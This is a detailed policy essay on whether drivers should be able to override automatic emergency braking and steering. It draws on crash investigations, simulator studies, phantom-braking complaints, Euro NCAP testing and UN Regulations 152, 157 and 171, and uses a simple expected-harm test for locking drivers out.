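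A driver may also be unable to recognise a wrong intervention and cancel it in time. The driver has to make sense of a sudden jolt, check that the road is clear and remember which control releases the brakes. When a car brakes for no reason on a motorway, the danger grows as it slows and the traffic behind catches up, so a late override can still help. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the driver cancels the braking after 1.15 seconds, the car loses about 21 km/h. Without an override, a car travelling at 130 km/h would brake for seven seconds and stop in its lane.

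Even if drivers are too slow to cancel a wrong intervention, that is a weak argument for a lock-out, because an override that nobody can use in time does no harm by itself. It does harm when a driver triggers it by mistake, which can happen very quickly. In Paris, the accelerator cancelled the braking after about 0.3 seconds, less time than the model driver takes just to evaluate a risk.

### Reactions to unexpected braking

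*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which the car's automatic emergency braking activated for no reason. The 32 drivers could cancel the braking with the accelerator, but 25 failed to do so, although the researchers had told 16 of the 32 about the system in the way that real owner's manuals do.

Only seven drivers (22%) managed to override the braking. Under ISO 26262, at least 90% must be able to avoid the harm for a fault to count as normally controllable. The sample is small, and failing to cancel the braking does not always lead to a crash, since that depends on the traffic behind. Even so, a developer could not reasonably cite the accelerator override as proof that drivers can control phantom braking. Lowering the override threshold would help drivers who press the accelerator too lightly, but not those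 who never think to press it.

Some drivers prepare to override the car before they need to. One Tesla user interviewed for *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) almost always kept a foot on the accelerator while the car drove, to override sudden braking quickly, and felt very safe doing so. This driver would probably be faster than most people in the simulator. But a foot on the accelerator is further from the brake, and a startled driver may press down in a real emergency. Another driver in the study felt safe because the car had braked for the vehicle ahead faster than the driver could have.

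### Reactions to unexpected steering

Automatic steering gives the driver even less time to correct a mistake. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it wrongly swerves at 7 metres per second squared, it reaches the lane marking in 0.48 seconds, well before drivers whose hands are off the wheel can react. At 1 metre per second squared, roughly the limit Regulation 157 sets for an ordinary lane change, it takes 1.26 seconds. Designers can therefore give drivers more time by limiting how hard the function steers, although a gentler swerve avoids fewer obstacles.

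A driver who is already holding the wheel can resist automatic steering before deciding to. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) put forty people in a simulator where the car steered by itself when they faced a collision they could not avoid. The participants repeated the drive after being told to hold the wheel loosely, and later experienced a false alarm. Most participants held on to the wheel.

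*Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (2015) reports that drivers in a European research project tended to hold the wheel and disturb the automatic steering, which can spoil a correct manoeuvre. It adds that most drivers brake in an emergency even when swerving would work better. One remedy is to lock out the driver's steering completely by disconnecting the steering wheel from the road wheels while the car swerves. But the driver must still be able to correct a false activation, such as a swerve towards oncoming traffic.

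*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) raises the same objection, that a driver may be unable to prevent a collision because the wheel is disconnected. In its simulator experiment, the automation stayed inactive near an obstacle for half the participants and steered when it should not have for the other half. Testing both faults is important because a disconnected wheel looks best in trials where the automation makes no mistakes.

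### How long a lock-out could last

If a car locks out the driver because there is too little time to judge, the lock-out should end once the driver has had that time. During the first half second of emergency braking, a harder press on the accelerator can hardly be a considered response to the braking, so a car that ignored it would take little from a driver who was reacting. But it would block a driver who had already decided to accelerate, for example to clear a junction. Reaction times cannot show whether such drivers outnumber those who press the wrong pedal, which is a question of reliability.

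At low speed, a short lock-out may be enough. The Paris car was going a little under 20 km/h, and braking at 9 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 0.6 seconds. But the driver kept his foot down for about twenty seconds, so the accelerator would also have had to stay disabled until he released it and pressed it again.

Even under full braking, a car travelling at 130 km/h takes four seconds to stop. An attentive driver can look at the road and judge the situation well before then, so locking the driver out until the car stops would need a justification other than lack of time. Above about 46 km/h, timing is a reason not to lock out the driver's steering, because a driver may still be able to swerve when it is too late to stop.

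## Whether the car or the driver is more often wrong when they disagree

The car and driver disagree when, for example, the car brakes while the driver presses the accelerator, or the driver steers against the car. Preventing the driver from overriding the car is worthwhile only if drivers are wrong often enough in these cases, and with serious enough consequences, to outweigh the harm done when the car is wrong and nobody inside can stop it.

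### A test for a lock-out

Let *p* be the probability that the car is right, given that the driver opposes it. Let *H_o* be the average harm of a mistaken override, as when a driver cancels braking for a pedestrian who really is there. Let *H_m* be the average harm of a false activation that the driver cannot interrupt, which may cause a rear-end collision but often causes only a fright. If the driver can override, each disagreement costs *p* × *H_o* on average. If the car locks the driver out, it costs (1 − *p*) × *H_m*. The lock-out does less harm only if

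p > H_m ÷ (H_m + H_o)

If the car's mistakes and the driver's mistaken overrides are equally harmful, the car has to be right in more than half of their disagreements to justify removing the override. The more harmful a mistaken override is by comparison, the less often the car has to be right.

A good system can still have a low *p*, because drivers seldom oppose braking that they can see is necessary. Most disagreements then come from false activations. The figures in this table are illustrative:

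| | Correct activations | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| Number per 100,000 km | 1 | 5 |
| Share that drivers override | 5% | 80% |
| Overrides per 100,000 km | 0.05 | 4 |

They give *p* = 0.05 ÷ 4.05, or about 0.012. If a mistaken override does ten times as much harm as an uninterruptible false activation, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. Since *p* is below that, the driver should keep the override. The lock-out would be better only if a mistaken override did more than 80 times as much harm. A more accurate system, with one false activation for every correct one, would raise *p* to only 0.06, which is still below 0.09.

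The result also depends on how well drivers distinguish false activations from correct ones. In the simulator study of unexpected braking, only 22% of drivers cancelled a false activation. Using 22% instead of 80% raises *p* to 0.04, and the override still does less harm. But if frightened drivers also cancelled 20% of the correct activations, *p* would be 0.15 and the lock-out would be the better choice.

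### Pedal error at standstill

Pedal error can reverse the result. The function that limits acceleration after a pedal error (ACPE) acts because the driver is pressing the accelerator, so the driver opposes nearly every correct activation. Raising only that share in the table, from 5% to 95%, gives *p* = 0.95 ÷ 4.95, or 0.19. This is above the threshold of 0.09, so the lock-out does less harm than allowing override, even though the car is wrong in about four out of five disagreements.

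The real figures at standstill probably favour the lock-out more than this, because few drivers floor the accelerator there on purpose and a false activation usually does little harm. A level crossing is an exception, because being stuck there could be as harmful as the crash the function is meant to prevent. The threshold there rises to 0.5, and allowing the override is again the better choice.

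BEA-TT summarises an official US analysis of just over 200 crashes in which Tesla drivers reported sudden, unintended acceleration. The analysts found from crash recorders, log files and video that the accelerator had reached at least 85% of its travel in 97% of the crashes, and that the cars had responded to the pedals as designed. Some 86% of the crashes happened in car parks, driveways and similar places, and nearly all within three seconds of the acceleration starting. About half involved drivers who had used the car for six months or less.

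The American regulator closed that case in August 2021, then took it up again in June 2023 after receiving a paper arguing that a voltage drop could make the electronics misread a light press on the accelerator as a heavy one. If that happened, a lock-out that relied on the same reading might not help. The data also cover only crashes, so they don't show how many drivers deliberately press the pedal just as hard near an obstacle, and *p* depends on that number too.

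### Paris, where both were wrong

The test assumes that overriding a false activation does no harm, but in Paris it did a great deal of harm. The car probably braked for no reason, and the driver then pressed the accelerator for twenty seconds without realising it.

BEA-TT thinks the driver mistook the automatic braking for regenerative braking, which slows an electric car and recovers energy when the driver eases off the accelerator. He had been controlling his speed that way all along the street, without touching the brake pedal, so when the car slowed too much he pressed the accelerator harder. The investigators suspect that driving mostly with one pedal had made him worse at finding the brake, although they had no studies to support this.

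To include such cases in the test, let *q* be the share of overridden false activations that turn into a runaway of this kind, and *H_r* the harm of a runaway. The expected harm from an override is then *p* × *H_o* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H_r* per disagreement. With the figures from the first example, and assuming that a runaway does 1,000 times as much harm as an uninterruptible false activation, the lock-out now does less harm if more than about one in 1,100 overridden false activations ends in a runaway. A single crash in Paris is not enough evidence to tell whether the true share is higher or lower.

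France raised this crash at the UN in September 2025. It also presented press reports of false braking and told GRVA that the French market surveillance authority, which checks vehicles already on sale, had received hundreds of reports. The carmakers' representative doubted that the braking rules were the main cause of the crash.

The French investigators' findings partly support him. BEA-TT concluded that the main cause was the driver's failure to realise he was pressing the wrong pedal. It also listed as contributing factors his unfamiliarity with the car and the fact that the accelerator could cancel the braking. It argued that the accelerator is a poor control for cancelling emergency braking, because the function is meant to act only when an obstacle is close ahead, and speeding up will not avoid the obstacle.

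That argument works for correct activations. In a false activation there is no obstacle, and a driver who wants to keep moving will naturally press the accelerator. The investigators conceded that there was no reason for the braking in Paris to continue, but treated this as a separate problem of reliability. The two problems are hard to separate, because the more often cars brake for nothing, which France also complained about, the stronger the case for letting drivers cancel the braking.

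### How many crashes AEB prevents

There is good evidence that AEB prevents crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, estimated in 2020 that AEB halves crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, and in 2022 that it reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. The US regulator cites both figures in its AEB standard, which is attached to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025). The regulator expects the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States.

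In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with the US government, published a larger study. It compared the crash records of cars with and without AEB, and found that those with it had 46% fewer front-to-rear crashes in model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% fewer in model years 2021 to 2023. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was much smaller, at about 9%. A 2021 study of American lorries found that collision warnings and automatic braking each cut rear-end crashes by just over 40%.

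These results support fitting AEB, but they do little to support preventing drivers from overriding it. Drivers could override many of the systems studied, so those systems reduced crashes with the override in place. Removing the override could reduce crashes further only where a driver cancelled correct braking, and the studies do not count those cases. Such figures also usually count only crashes in which the car with AEB hits another, so they miss those in which it brakes unnecessarily and is hit from behind.

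GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026) summarises Finnish crash investigators' analysis of 75 fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023 involving cars with AEB. AEB had started to brake in only two. In ten crashes, it lacked the function it needed, usually the ability to detect crossing traffic. In six, it was outside the conditions it was designed for, for example because of the car's speed. In another 14, a car whose driver was not at fault could not detect an oncoming vehicle.

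In eight of the crashes, about 11%, the driver's input had prevented AEB from activating. This is the most direct evidence that an override can lead to deaths. But the summary doesn't list the inputs, and some drivers may have been steering away from a collision that braking could not have prevented. A sample of fatal crashes also excludes every case in which AEB worked and everyone survived, so two out of 75 is not a success rate. It also excludes drivers who safely cancelled a false activation, and without knowing how many there were, we can't calculate *p* from the eight cases.

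### What drivers do while the car brakes

To estimate *p*, researchers need records of ordinary interventions as well as crashes. Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025), in *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour*, analysed tens of thousands of interventions by the emergency braking systems of Volvo and Renault lorries. Operators had registered the lorries in France and Germany, and the data came from 2019 to 2021. Each record covers three seconds before the intervention and three seconds after it. (Two of the three researchers worked for Volvo.)

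Most of these drivers were doing the same as the system. In about 77% of cases they were already braking when the collision warning came. The system went on to full emergency braking in fewer than 5% of cases, and in 98% of those the driver was already braking.

The researchers looked at 117 cases on motorway-type roads in which the driver had not braked before the warning. Only three drivers (2.6%) pressed the accelerator again towards the end of the warning, possibly to override the system. Another 31% or so had the accelerator down before the warning and kept it down afterwards. They may not have noticed the danger or may have thought the warning a nuisance, but the reason is unknown because the lorries had no cameras in the cab.

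This uncertainty greatly affects the estimate. Replacing the 5% in the first example with 2.6% gives a *p* of 0.006, while 31% gives 0.07. Both values of *p* are below the threshold, but neither percentage is a true override rate, because the 117 drivers were a selected group who had not braked in time. Schindler and colleagues also kept only cases in which the vehicle ahead stayed the same throughout. This probably removed many false activations, so the data cannot show how often drivers override them.

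In a separate set of 56 cases, the driver had not braked before full emergency braking began. Nine of these drivers (16%) never braked. They had been following closely, on average about 17 metres behind the vehicle ahead at 75 km/h. Such drivers need the car to brake for them and do not oppose it when it does.

Most of the professional lorry drivers had braked before the warning, but car drivers may behave differently. In an American study of 2,000 cars from 2018, drivers were already slowing down in only 33% of interventions, and in 48% they did not brake at all.

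Crash recorders could supply some of the missing data by showing how often drivers cancel correct braking before a crash. The standard recorder under UN rules saves only the five seconds before impact, with two readings a second. In the Paris crash, the driver cancelled the braking about twenty seconds before the final impact, so this recorder missed it. BEA-TT could reconstruct the override only from a separate log that Tesla keeps. The investigators recommended longer recordings with more frequent readings, and thought thirty seconds a sensible minimum. They also want recorders to cover every system that can act on the controls. They cite a US estimate that the memory for twenty seconds of data at ten readings a second would cost about a third of a cent per car.

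### Complaints about false braking

Most of the evidence that cars brake for no reason comes from drivers' accounts. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'* reports a complaint by eleven motorists. One says that her Ford was travelling at about 100 km/h on a motorway in August 2025 when it stopped suddenly and veered towards the safety barrier, and that her 15-year-old son grabbed the wheel to keep the car out of oncoming traffic. Her insurer held her responsible. Another says that her Dacia has braked for no reason so often that she now turns automatic emergency braking off before every trip.

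False braking therefore leads some people to give up the protection. A lock-out might make this worse, because drivers who cannot interrupt a false activation have more reason to switch the function off in advance. The test above compares only what happens during a disagreement, so it leaves out this effect.

It is unclear whether AEB caused all of these events. The owner of a new Cupra told The Connexion that during one unexplained stop the car sounded its horn, tightened the seat belts, closed the windows and set off an SOS alarm, and that he could not steer. Some of this would also fit a function that stops the car when the driver seems unconscious. He says the car stored no record of a fault. The manufacturers had disputed that there was a problem.

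Press reports also confuse different functions. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of 'phantom breaking'* describes cars that slow sharply on a motorway after reading a 70 km/h sign meant for an exit. This is a speed assistance error, and drivers can usually correct it with the accelerator without cancelling any emergency braking. The article also reports that people at first linked a Romanian crash that killed seven in January 2026 to driver assistance, but investigators found that the car had not been using lane assistance and that the driver had taken alcohol, cocaine and cannabis.

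Brussels Signal reported that French drivers had submitted more than 300 detailed accounts by mid-2025. In October 2025 the French transport ministry opened an online questionnaire and a technical survey of manufacturers. Belgium's road safety institute later began its own inquiry, and the market surveillance authority is also investigating the eleven drivers' case.

The number of complaints doesn't show how often AEB brakes falsely, because the share of false activations that drivers report is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that five million cars with AEB each cover 12,000 km a year. At the first example's rate of five false activations per 100,000 km, they would brake falsely three million times a year, and 300 complaints would represent one event in 10,000. The same 300 complaints would also fit a far lower rate of false activations if drivers reported a larger share of them. The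 French survey of manufacturers may be more useful than the questionnaire, because manufacturers may have records of activations that nobody complained about.

American authorities have received similar complaints for years. In April 2024 the US regulator widened an inquiry into false braking on nearly three million Honda cars, after reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. These are also reports, and an inquiry does not confirm a defect.

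A recall is stronger evidence, because the manufacturer accepts that there is a fault. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and, in some cases, false emergency braking. One faulty update can therefore affect thousands of cars at once, which is a reason to be careful with lock-outs, since it could leave all those drivers without an override just when they needed it. A recall gives the number of cars affected, but not how often each one brakes unnecessarily.

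### Why it is hard to call an activation false

Even with complete records, someone has to decide which activations were false. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, distinguish three meanings of a necessary intervention: one the driver would want, one that responds to a dangerous situation, and one without which a collision would have happened. If a car brakes hard as a cyclist passes within a few inches, the braking could count as necessary under the first two meanings but not the third.

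The third meaning, which sounds the most objective, requires knowing what would have happened without the braking, and nobody can observe that once the driver has reacted. If the driver brakes after a warning and there is no collision, the braking may or may not have prevented one.

Betschinske and Peters tried to reconstruct the missing outcome. They ran a simple AEB program on drone recordings of real traffic and noted each moment when it would have braked. They then checked whether the car would have hit the other road user if it had followed its recorded path but kept the acceleration it had when the program predicted the collision. They took the other road user's movements from the recording. They counted the activation as correct if there would have been a collision and as false if not.

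The method removes the effect of the driver's later braking or accelerating, but not of steering, because it uses the path the driver actually took. If a driver swerved at the last moment and just missed a pedestrian, a correct activation would look false. The rules also deliberately treat doubtful cases as false, because the researchers considered it more dangerous to overlook a false activation than to count one too many.

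The method classified 36 of the 204 evaluated activations as correct and 168 as false. This is close to the one-to-five ratio in the example but does not confirm that ratio, because no carmaker would sell a program this simple.

Three engineers also viewed the same activations from above and rated on a five-point scale whether each was correct. Their ratings were identical in 73% of cases, and some of the remaining differences were small. On average, the engineers' ratings were closer to the method's results than to one another's, although this was not true of one engineer, who often gave neutral or hedged answers. An observer may also mistakenly approve when a car brakes for an object that isn't there, if something else nearby looks dangerous.

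Small labelling errors could change the answer. In the first example, drivers override four false activations per 100,000 km. Suppose a tenth of these were really correct, and observers misjudged them because the driver accelerated and happened to avoid a crash. Then 0.45 of the 4.05 overridden activations would be correct, and *p* would rise from 0.012 to 0.11. This is above the threshold of 0.09, so the lock-out would be the better choice.

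### What the tests measure

Most tests check whether a car brakes when it should. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their star ratings in Europe, had found that the Paris model's automatic braking performed very well. BEA-TT noted that Euro NCAP tested only detection and reaction, in uncluttered surroundings and good weather. The UN test for false activations leaves 4.5 metres between two parked cars, but the lane in Paris was only four metres wide, and it was dark.

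Euro NCAP has since made its tests more varied. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, reports that cars that did well under ideal conditions sometimes did worse after small, realistic changes. In the test where the car ahead brakes, Euro NCAP used to run four combinations of speed, distance and braking. Since January 2026, it has drawn its tests from eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact.

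For frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the points come from a standard range of conditions and about 10% from harder ones, such as higher speeds or a smaller overlap between the vehicles. The last 10% comes from what Euro NCAP calls robustness layers, which add complications such as a change in how hard the car ahead brakes. For some of these layers, the manufacturer predicts how its car will perform and Euro NCAP checks the prediction in randomly chosen tests. A car that does worse than predicted fails that layer. The rating also covers pedal error at low speed, but Euro NCAP does not plan to add robustness layers for pedal error until 2029.

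These changes should reward systems that detect real dangers more consistently. They are a weaker test of false activations, because in nearly all scenarios a collision is coming. Euro NCAP does assess whether interventions in normal driving might annoy drivers, but mainly for lane support. A manufacturer could gain points by making its system quicker to brake and lose few for the extra false activations.

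American carmakers have raised a similar objection to the US standard, FMVSS 127. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation gave no reasons in its court petition challenging the standard, but the association had argued publicly in 2024 that the standard would make cars brake so early that drivers behind would hit them.

The standard requires a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h to avoid all contact without help from the driver. On a dry road, the car must therefore start braking at least 1.2 seconds before impact, whereas a driver can still swerve clear until about 0.7 seconds before. As a result, the car will sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer round the obstacle. In those cases the driver may be right, and the braking puts the vehicle behind at risk.

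On the other side, NHTSA reported that many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided contact in its tests, even at higher speeds than its procedures required at the time. These track tests do not measure how often the same cars would brake needlessly in traffic, and the association's argument does not include that figure either. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data about activations instead of testing for false ones. Such data could have provided the figure, but the agency kept the tests for false activations.

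### The UN working group

The September 2025 dispute led to a workshop in January 2026 and then to the new UN working group on AEB. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) records that Germany had its own list of improvements, including better detection of pedestrians at night and work on AEB for pedal error. The pedal error work could bring back the Paris problem in another form, because a car that recognised pedal error might keep braking when the driver floored the accelerator.

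According to GlobalAutoRegs, when governments discussed the group in January, Japan said AEB had contributed to its record-low road deaths in 2025. Canada reported that AEB performance in its tests varied with the colour of a pedestrian's clothes and was best with blue trousers and a black shirt. The carmakers' representative warned that wider tests could lead to more false activations.

The group first met on 22 April 2026, when it heard the Finnish results and asked all countries for accident data. It covers cars and light vans but not heavy vehicles. Its original task on false activations was to investigate whether avoiding them was feasible. A later, more specific proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AEGS2 informal group*, is to examine whether the regulation could include updated requirements to prevent them.

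The draft agenda for the group's third meeting, on 24 and 25 September 2026, had no separate item on false activations, which the work plan leaves to a later stage. A fourth meeting is due in Tokyo from 2 to 4 November, and the group has until September 2028 to deliver a revised text of Regulation 152. The group cannot learn from accident data alone how often drivers are right to override, because a driver who correctly cancels a false activation usually has no accident to report.

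## Where emergency action ends and discretionary decisions begin

Even if a car brakes more reliably than its driver, it may still be wrong to let the car decide when to overtake. People who would let a car refuse commands in an emergency therefore also consider the kind of decision involved. An emergency function has one undisputed aim, avoiding an imminent collision, and it acts briefly before returning control to the driver. A discretionary decision involves several aims, such as arriving sooner and leaving more room for a cyclist, which reasonable drivers weigh differently.

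The EU's General Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex) includes this aim in its definition of emergency braking, but its definition of emergency lane keeping is vaguer. The lane-keeping system must help at least when the car is leaving its lane, or about to, and a collision "might be imminent", so a function built to that wording could steer against a driver who is in no danger.

Handing control back is easier to define. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance that steers the car and controls its speed under the driver's supervision. If emergency braking stops a car using this assistance, the car must not set off again until the driver does something, which leaves the decision to continue with the driver.

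### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

Researchers usually sort driving decisions into three levels, which the psychologist John Michon set out in 1985. Strategic decisions concern the trip, such as the destination and route, and can take minutes or hours. Tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake or pull out into a gap, take seconds. Operational decisions are the small corrections to steering and speed that drivers constantly make, mostly without thinking.

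The standard scale of driving automation uses the same division and leaves strategic decisions outside the driving task. Regulation 171 defines operational functions as the basic control actions that move the vehicle, and tactical functions as the planning and choice of manoeuvres in real time.

Letting the car overrule the driver only on operational decisions works just for clear cases, such as emergency braking, which is operational, and the choice of route, which is strategic. The operational, tactical and strategic levels sort decisions by how long they take, and people can disagree about quick decisions too. When a car passes a cyclist on a narrow road, a steering correction of 30 centimetres shifts risk between the cyclist and the oncoming traffic. Moving to the hard shoulder after the driver has collapsed is a tactical decision, but hardly anyone would object to the car making it.

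Drivers control speed at all three levels. They adjust it from moment to moment with the pedals and plan it when they overtake, and a driver who is late for a flight may decide to drive fast before even leaving home.

The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so even very hard braking does not count. Several movements can count as one manoeuvre if they follow one another closely and serve a single tactical goal, such as changing lanes to turn at a junction. A driver who agrees to the turn may therefore have agreed to the lane change too.

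### Lane changes under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, draws the line with numbers. It has one set of limits for regular lane changes and another for lane changes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, when the car is bringing itself to a stop because nobody has taken over. These are the limits in the United Nations text that took effect in January 2023:

| | Regular lane change | During a minimal risk manoeuvre |
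|---|---|---|
| When the car may do it | It has a reason, such as a slower vehicle ahead or a traffic rule | The lane change minimises risk in the circumstances |
| Hardest braking it may impose on a faster vehicle behind | 3.0 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| Smallest gap to that vehicle | The distance the car covers in 1.0 s | The distance it covers in 0.5 s towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, otherwise 1.0 s |
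| Smallest gap to a vehicle behind that is no faster | The distance that vehicle covers in 1.0 s | The distance it covers in 0.7 s |

The limits on braking and gap together imply how far away a faster vehicle must be when the car starts to cross the lane marking:

distance = Δv × B + Δv² ÷ 2A + v × C

Here *v* is the car's speed, Δ*v* is how much faster the other vehicle is going, *B* is the delay before its driver brakes, *A* is the braking limit and *C* is the gap in seconds. For example, a car travelling at a steady 60 km/h is about to move into a slower lane, where a van is approaching from behind at 90 km/h. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the van must be at least 32 metres away for a regular lane change and at least 21 metres away during a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the car has already signalled for three seconds and moved visibly sideways for one, the regulation allows the calculation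 for a minimal risk manoeuvre to omit the delay, which reduces the minimum distance to 18 metres.

In an emergency, the car must still take the van driver into account, but it may require more of him. In a regular lane change, the car must also aim not to make him brake at all, especially if it is changing lanes only to overtake. The regulation allows lane changes to overtake a slower vehicle but does not specify how much slower that vehicle must be, so a manufacturer could design a car that overtakes at every opportunity or one that stays behind lorries.

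The regulation does not require the car to let the driver request or refuse a lane change. If the driver uses the indicator, the car must prompt them to take over, so they can decide whether to overtake only by driving manually.

### Who decides on a lane change under UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 has applied since September 2024 and distinguishes manoeuvres by who starts them:

- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands the car to change lanes, without a prompt from the system, and the car does so when it is safe.
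- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes the lane change and waits for the driver to agree. In some BMWs, drivers can agree by looking at the door mirror.
- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives notice and goes ahead unless the driver intervenes.

If the driver does nothing, the car stays in its lane in the first two cases and leaves it in the third. On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, this is the step from level 5 (approval) to level 6 (veto).

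The car may propose a driver-confirmed manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and must not propose one if it detects that the manoeuvre would force others to brake or swerve unreasonably. Even after the driver has agreed, the car must not start if the reason no longer applies or something is blocking the way. Requiring both the driver's consent and the car's checks is sensible for a discretionary decision, because either can prevent a bad lane change.

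The two UN regulations set the same braking limit of 3.0 m/s² for a vehicle approaching from behind, but they make different assumptions about vehicles the sensors cannot detect. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, an automated car under Regulation 157 must assume that a vehicle just beyond the range of its rear sensors is travelling at 160 km/h, while under Regulation 171 it may assume 130 km/h. For a car changing lanes at 100 km/h, the formula then gives a rear sensor range of about 81 metres under Regulation 157 and 43 metres under Regulation 171. For Regulation 171, the drafters presumably expected a supervising driver to look in the mirror. A later change to Regulation 157 allows regular lane changes only on roads where the car can judge and respond to the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025).

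The original Regulation 171 named system-initiated manoeuvres but left most of the requirements for them blank, though it did specify that the car should announce them at least three seconds ahead where possible. GlobalAutoRegs describes an early proposal to enable them and to let cars skip the usual request to keep a hand on the wheel. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish edition, dates the first series of amendments to 26 September 2025. That November, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the UN working party was still clarifying how the regulation applied to system-initiated manoeuvres.

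### The 2026 amendments

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The amendments extend system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and to periods when the driver's hands are off the wheel. They will probably apply from early 2027, because such amendments normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies governments.

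In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation in Brussels, explains that the rules let a car overtake without asking the driver. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it on all other roads, including city streets. The car checks that the driver is looking ahead. The council objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and that drivers will have less and less to do while remaining fully responsible.

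In January 2026, China's representative also asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each version adds new uses and does not correct safety defects in the previous one. The reply did not address whether such evidence existed. Norway also feared that the changes would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the drafting group has since paused its work until it receives new proposals and has asked for feedback on how the regulation works in practice.

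Under the original regulation, the driver can override the assistance at any time by braking or accelerating harder than the system or by turning the wheel. But an override is a poor substitute for consent when the decision is discretionary. A driver who is asked first can decline a lane change and stay in his lane. If he notices the change only when the car is halfway across, he must either finish a manoeuvre he did not want or steer back into a lane that another vehicle may have started to enter.

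The three seconds of notice are therefore the driver's best time to refuse. An attentive driver can check a mirror and refuse within three seconds, and a car at 130 km/h covers 108 metres in that time. The council objects that many drivers will not be attentive. This is a strong objection, because the car proceeds unless the driver refuses.

### Evasive steering

Steering round an obstacle is as urgent as emergency braking, but it can put somebody else in danger. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 km/h when it detects a stationary lorry 0.8 seconds ahead. If it brakes at 9 metres per second squared, it hits the lorry at about 36 km/h, and belted occupants will probably survive. It could instead swerve into the next lane just in time to avoid the lorry. If a motorcyclist is in that lane, swerving may spare the car's occupants injury but kill the motorcyclist.

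Braking mostly leaves the risk with the people who were already in danger, though it can also endanger anyone following too closely. Steering can shift the risk to someone who was not involved. Avoiding the collision is still indisputably the right aim, but people can dispute whether the car should endanger a bystander to do it.

Regulation 157 handles this with a set of conditions for what it calls an evasive lane crossing:

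- The car must have enough information about the traffic in front, beside and behind.
- Crossing the lane marking must be at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
- The swerve must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force another vehicle to brake "unmanageably".
- The car must aim not to swerve if the danger was already within range of its sensors before it became imminent.

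The last condition stops a manufacturer from using the swerve to make up for braking too late. The braking that the car may force on other road users is limited to 3.0 m/s² in ordinary traffic and 3.7 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the third condition sets its limit in words, without a number. A fixed figure would be hard to justify when the alternative might be a fatal crash, but without one the manufacturer has to decide how much danger to a following driver is acceptable, and the testing body has to judge that decision.

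For ordinary cars, UN Regulation 79 generally keeps emergency steering within the lane. This rules out some swerves that would have saved lives, but it also prevents cars with only a few sensors from swerving into the next lane when it might not be clear.

The ninth rule of the 2017 German Ethics Commission forbids distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features, or offsetting one victim against another. Programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be acceptable, but those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. A car that swerved into a cyclist on a separate path to spare its own passengers would break that rule.

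The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids warned in 2016 against treating such cases as versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a person must choose on the spot whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. The outcomes there are certain, whereas with cars they are only probable, and many people can discuss years in advance what a car should do.

If the car has half a second to act, the driver is no better able than the car to weigh the lives at stake. Whoever wrote the software holds that discretion, and a live override does little to return it to the driver, so the values behind evasive steering need public rules. But the driver can still correct the car's factual mistakes, for example by seeing a cyclist the sensors missed and holding the wheel straight. Evasive steering should therefore yield to the driver's steering.

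### Speed assistance

Speed assistance enforces a rule that everyone has to obey, but usually there is no emergency. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required it on new models since July 2022 and on every new car since July 2024. Manufacturers can choose between warnings by sound or vibration, an accelerator that pushes back against the foot, and a function that holds the car to the limit. Whichever they choose, Article 6 requires that drivers can still exceed the indicated speed. Drivers can also switch the system off, but it must be on again the next time the car starts.

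Regulation 171 is slightly stricter for cars that control their own speed under supervision. When the speed limit drops below the car's set speed, the car must slow to the new limit, though the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change first. The driver can still press the accelerator, but the car must not let them set a standing offset, such as 10 km/h above every limit. This is a good way to treat speeding, a discretionary decision that is also an offence, because the driver has to make that decision each time.

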